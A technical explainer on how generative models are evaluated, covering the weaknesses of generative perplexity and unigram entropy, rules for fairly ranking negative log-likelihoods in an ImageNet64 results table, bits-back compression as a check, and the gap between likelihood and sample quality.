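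Many papers also report unigram entropy, the entropy of the token frequencies within a sample, to guard against repetitive text. In these tests it mostly stayed between 5.2 and 5.7 nats, the range of most OpenWebText passages, so it gave no obvious sign of a problem. For one combination it ranged from 5.07 to 5.89 at the lowest number of steps, so not every reversal involved normal-looking text. If the KL divergence stays the same, lowering the entropy of the samples by 0.3 nats per token cuts generative perplexity by 26%.

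Pynadath and colleagues propose running each model at many temperatures and plotting generative perplexity against unigram entropy to get curves they call generative frontiers. One can then compare two models at the same entropy, for example the OpenWebText average of 5.43 nats. If the entropies of the samples really are equal, the model with the lower generative perplexity has the smaller KL divergence from the scoring model. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this method.

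The curves can cross, and then no single model is best. Duo did best when the models matched the entropy of human text, but CANDI did best when they matched its perplexity.

The weakest assumption is that unigram entropy ranks models in the same order as the true entropy of their samples. Pynadath and colleagues defend it by noting that unigram entropy approximates an upper bound on the true entropy per token. But a model with a higher bound can still have a lower entropy. Unigram entropy is also much larger than the true entropy. Franca and Tong found that real OpenWebText passages have a unigram entropy of 5.48 nats and a perplexity of 17.1 under the scoring model, or 2.84 nats per token. Subtracting the unigram entropy from 2.84 would give a KL divergence of −2.64 nats, but KL divergence can't be negative.

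Franca and Tong built a generator that exploits this weakness. It cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order and produces the same meaningless text every time. Its output distribution therefore has zero entropy, but the unigram entropy within each sample is 5.93 nats. Its generative perplexity is 19.6. Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters, has a worse generative perplexity of 20.7 and a lower unigram entropy of 5.32 nats, so a comparison based on these two metrics would rank the meaningless text higher.

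CoBit-M, a trained model, showed a milder version of the problem. It had the best generative perplexity of the trained models, 19.3, and a normal unigram entropy of 5.39. But its samples overlapped heavily with one another, and it came last among the trained models on measures that compare whole collections of generated and real text.

To catch such repetition, Franca and Tong also recommend measuring the entropy at each position across samples, which is zero if every sample is the same. This is only an upper limit on the true entropy, because it ignores dependence between positions. They therefore advise against relying on any single score, and suggest combining diversity measures with judgements of individual samples and several comparisons between generated and real text.

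## Reading a published table and making a fair comparison

A table of results on ImageNet64, a set of photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, includes many kinds of negative log-likelihood (NLL) in one ranking. Guth and colleagues compiled the first eight rows, which include their own method, dual score matching. Yu and colleagues added the ninth. The scores are in bits per dimension.

| Method | Image version | Flips in training | From density to whole-number pixels | Type of number | NLL |
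|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | older | no | adds 8 bits | normalised | 3.81 |
| PixelCNN | older | no | not needed | normalised | 3.57 |
| I-DDPM | older | no | adds 8 bits | upper bound | 3.54 |
| VDM | older | no | not needed | upper bound | 3.40 |
| Flow matching | newer | no | uniform noise (variant) | normalised | 3.31 |
| NFDM | older | yes | uniform noise (variant) | normalised | 3.20 |
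| TarFlow | older | yes | uniform noise | normalised | 2.99 |
| Dual score matching | newer | yes | adds 8 bits | estimate | 3.36 |
| stNCE-s with denoising loss | newer | yes | adds 8 bits | estimate | 2.94 |

Glow and TarFlow are flows, and PixelCNN is an autoregressive network. VDM and I-DDPM (Nichol and Dhariwal, 2021, *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*) are diffusion models. Flow matching trains a deterministic flow from noise to images, and NFDM is a diffusion model that also learns how to add the noise. The last two rows are energy-based models.

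### Why the scores disagree

Guth and colleagues name three causes of disagreement and say these can shift an NLL by half a bit per dimension or more, while the whole table spans only 0.87 bits.

One cause is a difference in the data. The two versions of ImageNet64 differ by about 0.3 bits if the gap measured on smaller images also holds at this size, and cropping or flipping can change the entropy further.

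Another is the conversion from a density to probabilities for whole-number pixels. Guth and colleagues estimate that adding uniform noise, instead of just adding 8 bits, changes the NLL by 0.1 to 0.5 bits, and that learned noise improves it by another 0.1. The variant of uniform noise used in the flow matching and NFDM rows improves it by 0.04. Guth and colleagues also cite Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), whose NLL fell by more than 2 bits when they modelled whole numbers directly. That reduction is at least ten times the penalty that Nielsen and Winther measured for uniform noise on CIFAR-10, so most of it probably has another cause.

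The remaining cause is the type of number reported. For a diffusion model, the choice of method alone can change it by up to 0.5 bits.

Some entries in the table are guesses, because the original papers often left out details. Guth and colleagues guessed which version of the images a paper used and whether it used flips. If a paper didn't mention noise, they assumed it had added 8 bits. Yu and colleagues copied these entries unchanged.

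At least one of the table's guesses looks wrong, namely that Glow adds 8 bits to a density at the raw pixel values. Kingma and Dhariwal define their objective with uniform noise added to the pixels, plus a constant for the bin width. Glow's 3.81 is then an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of whole-number images, whereas a figure based on the density at the raw pixels could be too high or too low.

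It is also uncertain which version of the ImageNet64 images TarFlow used. Zhai and colleagues cite van den Oord and colleagues for their unconditional ImageNet64 experiments, which suggests they used the older images. But by the time their paper appeared in late 2024, only unofficial copies of those images were available.

The label "normalised" describes only the density. TarFlow's score is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of whole-number pixels. The flow matching and NFDM scores are also upper bounds, with some additional numerical error. PixelCNN's score is the only exact one in the table.

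### When one score can be ranked above another

Suppose models A and B are both normalised and both papers scored the same test images. Let N_A and N_B be the models' true NLLs, and let U_A and U_B be upper bounds on them.

If both papers report exact values, the model with the lower value has the smaller KL divergence, apart from sampling error.

If A has a bound and B has an exact value, a bound below the exact value settles the matter:

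N_A ≤ U_A < N_B.

Model A is better by at least N_B − U_A, and a looser bound would only mean that its true lead is larger.

If model B's exact value N_B is below model A's upper bound U_A, the comparison does not show which model is better, because the true N_A could be on either side of N_B. In the four-symbol example, the better model's bound was above the uniform model's exact value. For A to be better, its bound would have to be loose by more than U_A − N_B, and a reader can judge whether that is likely.

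Two bounds prove nothing either. Let g_A and g_B be the gaps between the bounds and the true NLLs. Then

N_A − N_B = (U_A − U_B) − (g_A − g_B),

so the bounds give the right order only if the gaps differ by less than the bounds do, or differ in the helpful direction. In the comparison by Cremer and colleagues, the bounds of two variational autoencoders differed by 4.8 nats, but their gaps differed by 8.5, which reversed the order.

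Readers need an error range to rank an estimated NLL against others. If a paper reports 2.94 and shows that the error is at most 0.02 either way, the true NLL is between 2.92 and 2.96. Without such a range, the true value could be far from 2.94.

In all these cases, the comparison depends on the lowest and highest true NLL that each model could have, given what its paper reports. Model A is better than model B if A's highest possible NLL is below B's lowest. If the ranges overlap, the published numbers aren't enough to tell which model is better.

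### Applying the rules to the table

The verdicts below take the table's image versions as correct.

| Comparison | Kinds of number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| VDM 3.40, PixelCNN 3.57 | bound below exact value | VDM better by at least 0.17 |
| TarFlow 2.99, PixelCNN 3.57 | bound below exact value | TarFlow better by at least 0.58 |
| PixelCNN 3.57, Glow 3.81 | exact value below bound | not proved |
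| TarFlow 2.99, VDM 3.40 | two bounds | not proved |
| stNCE-s 2.94, dual score matching 3.36 | two estimates | needs error ranges |
| stNCE-s 2.94, TarFlow 2.99 | estimate and bound, different images | no ranking |

VDM's lead over PixelCNN depends on which version of ImageNet64 it used. It probably used the older one, because Zheng and colleagues list its ImageNet32 score under the older version. If it used the newer images, its bound of 3.40 would correspond to about 3.7 on the older ones, which is above PixelCNN's 3.57. TarFlow's lead is more robust, because even if it used the newer images, its score would correspond to about 3.3 on the older ones, still well below PixelCNN's.

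I-DDPM's bound is also below PixelCNN's exact value, but only by 0.03. If I-DDPM added 8 bits to a density, the conversion error could exceed this gap and have either sign. If the entry is another wrong guess and the bound is for whole-number pixels, I-DDPM is better.

PixelCNN is probably better than Glow. Glow would be better only if its bound were more than 0.24 bits too high, and the excess Nielsen and Winther measured on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.05 bits. TarFlow is probably better than VDM, because VDM would be better only if its bound were looser than TarFlow's by more than 0.41 bits. Both judgements depend on how loose the bounds are likely to be, and a better measurement could overturn them.

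The two energy-based models are the best-matched pair in the table because they match in every column. Yu and colleagues also followed Guth and colleagues in testing on the original validation set. Yu and colleagues' model leads by 0.42 bits per dimension, or about 5,200 bits per image. On the artificial mixture of MNIST digits, where the true density is known, the typical errors of stNCE-s and dual score matching were only 0.02 and 0.01 bits per dimension, too small to reverse the order. The lead is plausible but not established, because photographs are much harder to model and the artificial test did not include the version with the extra denoising loss.

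The 2.94 for stNCE-s can't be ranked against TarFlow's 2.99, because the lead is only 0.05 bits and the two rows differ in both image version and type of number. Adjusting for image version would put stNCE-s at roughly 3.2 on the older images, behind TarFlow. TarFlow's 2.99 is also an upper bound, so its true NLL could be lower, while the 2.94 could be too high or too low. Yu and colleagues describe their method as competitive with flow matching and better than dual score matching, but they don't claim that it beats TarFlow.

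### Scoring both models in the same way

A researcher who has both trained models can score them on the same images with one program. This removes differences in the data and the conversion, but the program's error can still vary between models, as it did when Wu and colleagues scored their six MNIST models with annealed importance sampling.

This approach would also work for energy-based models trained on noisy images. Guth and colleagues point out that the usual diffusion methods apply to their network, because the gradient of its energy can guide a diffusion sampler. One could therefore compute the standard upper bound for dual score matching and compare it with an exact value on the same images. Computing the bound would take hours instead of seconds. The bound would also describe the sampler rather than the energy function, so poor gradients could make it much worse than the estimate.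 Yu and colleagues warn that training with a classifier may produce less accurate gradients than score matching.

Reporting a lower bound next to the upper bound would show how large the error could be. Grosse and colleagues' bidirectional Monte Carlo gives such a bound, but only for simulated data, as Huang and colleagues also note. For photographs, researchers can therefore use it to check the estimator but not to bound the score.

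The lower limit that Kodama and Hinczewski derived for diffusion models has a similar problem. It is

NLL ≥ ½ (S₀ + S₁) − ½ ∫ Ṡ dt,

where S₀ is the entropy of the data, S₁ is the entropy of the pure noise, and Ṡ is the rate of change in entropy implied by the learned scores. For photographs, a published NLL can't safely replace the unknown S₀, because even an exact one is normally above the entropy. If the value used for S₀ were 0.2 bits too high, the limit would rise by 0.1 and might exceed the true NLL.

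Another option is to test on artificial data whose entropy is known. A score clearly below the entropy means the estimate is wrong, but a score above it could still combine a poor fit with an error in the model's favour. Yu and colleagues therefore also compared the learned and true densities point by point.

Artificial data can be too easy. In one test, Kodama and Hinczewski used 8-bit images with independent, uniform pixel values, which have an entropy of 8 bits per dimension. Any average NLL clearly below 8 would be wrong, but a model can pass this test without learning anything about edges or textures. A good autoregressive model could provide more realistic test data. Its average NLL on its own samples is an unbiased estimate of their entropy, so a researcher could generate a large set of images from it and train other models on them. The generated images would still lack some features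 of real photographs, and an estimator could fail on those features.

### Bits-back coding

Comparing a model's reported NLL with the length of a file compressed using that model will expose a reporting error, provided that the file can be decompressed. Ho, Lohn and Abbeel (2019) note in *Compression with Flows via Local Bits-Back Coding* that a code with lengths close to the NLL exists for any normalised model of discrete data. Such a code is hard to build, however, because a general-purpose one would require the probability of every possible image.

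For an autoregressive model, arithmetic coding solves this by encoding one value at a time. A latent-variable model needs a different method, bits-back coding. Sender and receiver share the distribution q(z) of the hidden variables, the decoder q(x | z) and the encoder r(z | x). The sender also has a stock of other bits waiting to go out, such as a compressed earlier image. To send an image x, the sender

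1. takes bits from the stock and uses them as the random numbers for drawing z from r(z | x), which removes −log₂ r(z | x) bits from the stock;
2. encodes x with q(x | z), which adds −log₂ q(x | z) bits;
3. encodes z with q(z), which adds −log₂ q(z) bits.

The receiver reverses this. Decoding z with q(z) makes it possible to decode x with q(x | z). The receiver now knows both, and can use r(z | x) to work out which bits the sender took from the stock. Those bits have arrived without being sent separately, so they don't count towards the cost of the image. The net length is

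log₂ r(z | x) − log₂ q(x | z) − log₂ q(z),

and its average over z is the negative evidence lower bound (ELBO).

For example, suppose z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and either value produces a certain image with probability 1/4. The image has probability 1/4 and an exact NLL of 2 bits. Sending z and then the image takes 1 + 2 = 3 bits. The true posterior gives 0 and 1 equal weight, so an encoder that matches it takes one bit from the stock to choose z. The receiver gets that bit back, so the net length is 2 bits. An encoder that always chooses 0 takes nothing from the stock, so the net length stays at 3 bits. An encoder that chooses 0 three-quarters of the time recovers 0.81 bits on average, for a net length of 2.19 bits. In each case the excess over 2 bits is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the posterior, which is the gap in the ELBO.

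Compression is the best case for comparing two bounds directly. Each bound is a code length that a working program can reach, so the model with the lower bound compresses better, however large the unknown gaps between the bounds and the true NLLs are. This ranking applies to each model together with its encoder. In the comparison by Cremer and colleagues, the autoencoder with the lower bound would compress the images better even though its estimated NLL was higher.

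### Bits-back coding for flows

A flow has no hidden variables to choose, because each image x corresponds to a single point f(x). Ho, Lohn and Abbeel create a choice by adding a tiny amount of noise. The sender uses bits from the stock to draw z from a narrow Gaussian around f(x). The sender then encodes x with a Gaussian of width σ around the image that z maps back to, and finally encodes z with the flow's noise distribution.

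The Gaussian around f(x) has the shape that a small round Gaussian around x would take after passing through the flow. The bits taken from the stock and the bits used to encode x therefore nearly cancel, leaving the log of the factor by which the flow stretches space at x, which is the correction in the change-of-variables formula. The net code length equals the flow's negative log-density plus a constant for the precision, with an error of order σ². Unlike with a variational autoencoder, no KL divergence is left over.

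This requires pixel values with many binary digits after the point, but stored pixels are whole numbers. The sender therefore uses more bits from the stock to draw the dequantisation noise, adds the noise to the image and encodes the result. The receiver rounds down to recover the image, and recovers the bits used for the noise from the remainder. The net length is the dequantisation bound.

Ho, Lohn and Abbeel tested this on their own version of Flow++, a flow with learned noise.

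| Bits per dimension | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet32 | ImageNet64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | 3.116 | 3.871 | 3.701 |
| Achieved code length | 3.118 | 3.875 | 3.703 |

The bounds use a single noise draw per image. The better-known score of 3.08 for Flow++ on CIFAR-10 averages over 16,384 draws, and this coder's code lengths are longer than that score. A comparison of code lengths should therefore use single-draw bounds.

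The coder needs about 40 bits per dimension to start on ImageNet32. A sender with no other data to transmit has to count these bits in the length of the first image. Averaged over 10,000 images, they add 0.004 bits per dimension, but over 20 images they add 2. Some variational autoencoders need about 2.5 bits per dimension to start, but their net length on ImageNet32 is 4.48 bits per dimension, compared with 3.88 for the flow. Which model compresses better could therefore depend on how many images the sender has.

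Coding speed can matter too. Encoding one ImageNet64 image with a flow took more than 22 minutes using a general method that computes the flow's full matrix of derivatives, but 0.7 seconds using a method that codes each layer separately. Autoregressive models had the shortest code lengths at the time, 2.80 on CIFAR-10 and 3.44 on ImageNet64, but decoding was extremely slow because the network had to run once for each value.

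No code corresponds to scores that sum to more than 1. The uniform model with a badly estimated normalising constant had a reported NLL of 1.68 bits for each of four symbols, so a message of ten symbols would take 16.8 bits. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 such messages but only 131,071 binary strings of at most 16 bits, including the empty string, so most messages would have to share a codeword with another. An energy-based model with the same fault could have an excellent reported score that no compressor could match. A compressor built on the model's gradients, using a diffusion sampler as the latent-variable model, would reach the sampler's bound rather than the reported score.

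### What a paper should report

Most of the guesswork in the ImageNet64 table would have been unnecessary if the original papers had given a few more details. A paper that reports an NLL should state

- the dataset version and number of test images, with the image size, bit depth, colour format and any cropping;
- any augmentation of the training data;
- the unit, the range of the pixel values and any constant added to the score;
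- how the density became a probability for whole-number pixels, and how many noise draws the score uses;
- whether the number is exact, an upper bound or an estimate, and for a diffusion model, which sampler it describes;
- the settings of the estimator, such as the number of steps or chains, the lowest noise level and the numerical precision;
- for an energy-based model, how the authors found the normalising constant and how large their error was on data with a known density;
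- the standard error over test images, ideally with the score of each image so that others can compare models image by image.

Settings can affect the score as much as the choice of model does. Nichol and Dhariwal started from an earlier diffusion model that scored 3.99 on ImageNet64 with 1,000 noise steps. Increasing the steps to 4,000 improved the score to 3.77. That 0.22-bit gain is larger than VDM's lead over PixelCNN.

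A paper should also label as an estimate any likelihood that a separately trained network predicts, which *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) calls a proxy.

### Likelihood and sample quality

Even a fair comparison of NLLs is weak evidence of which model produces better images. Theis and colleagues describe a mixture that samples from a good model 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. On ImageNet64, this mixture would score at most about 0.0005 bits per dimension worse than the good model alone, which is too little to change any score in the table. Any of the nine methods could therefore produce almost nothing but noise and still have the same published score.

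Conversely, if the other 99% of samples are training images with imperceptible noise, nearly all the output looks real, and the NLL again hardly changes. Theis and colleagues conclude that any model can be made to produce realistic samples with little reduction in its likelihood.

Guth and colleagues describe a related problem with how often a model produces each kind of image. If dog photographs make up 5% of the samples when they should make up 10%, the negative log-likelihood of each dog photograph rises by one bit in total, spread over thousands of dimensions. They calculate that their energies would have to be hundreds of times more accurate to get such frequencies right to within 10%.

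Likelihood is a better guide for tasks such as filling in missing pixels. When the mixture is given part of a real photograph, its predictions for the rest depend on how likely that part is to have come from the good model rather than the noise. At 3 bits per dimension for the good model and 8 for uniform noise, half of an ImageNet64 image favours the good model by about 30,000 bits, while the 99-to-1 odds favour the noise by fewer than 7. The mixture would therefore fill in the missing half almost exactly as the good model would, although 99% of the images it generates from scratch are noise.
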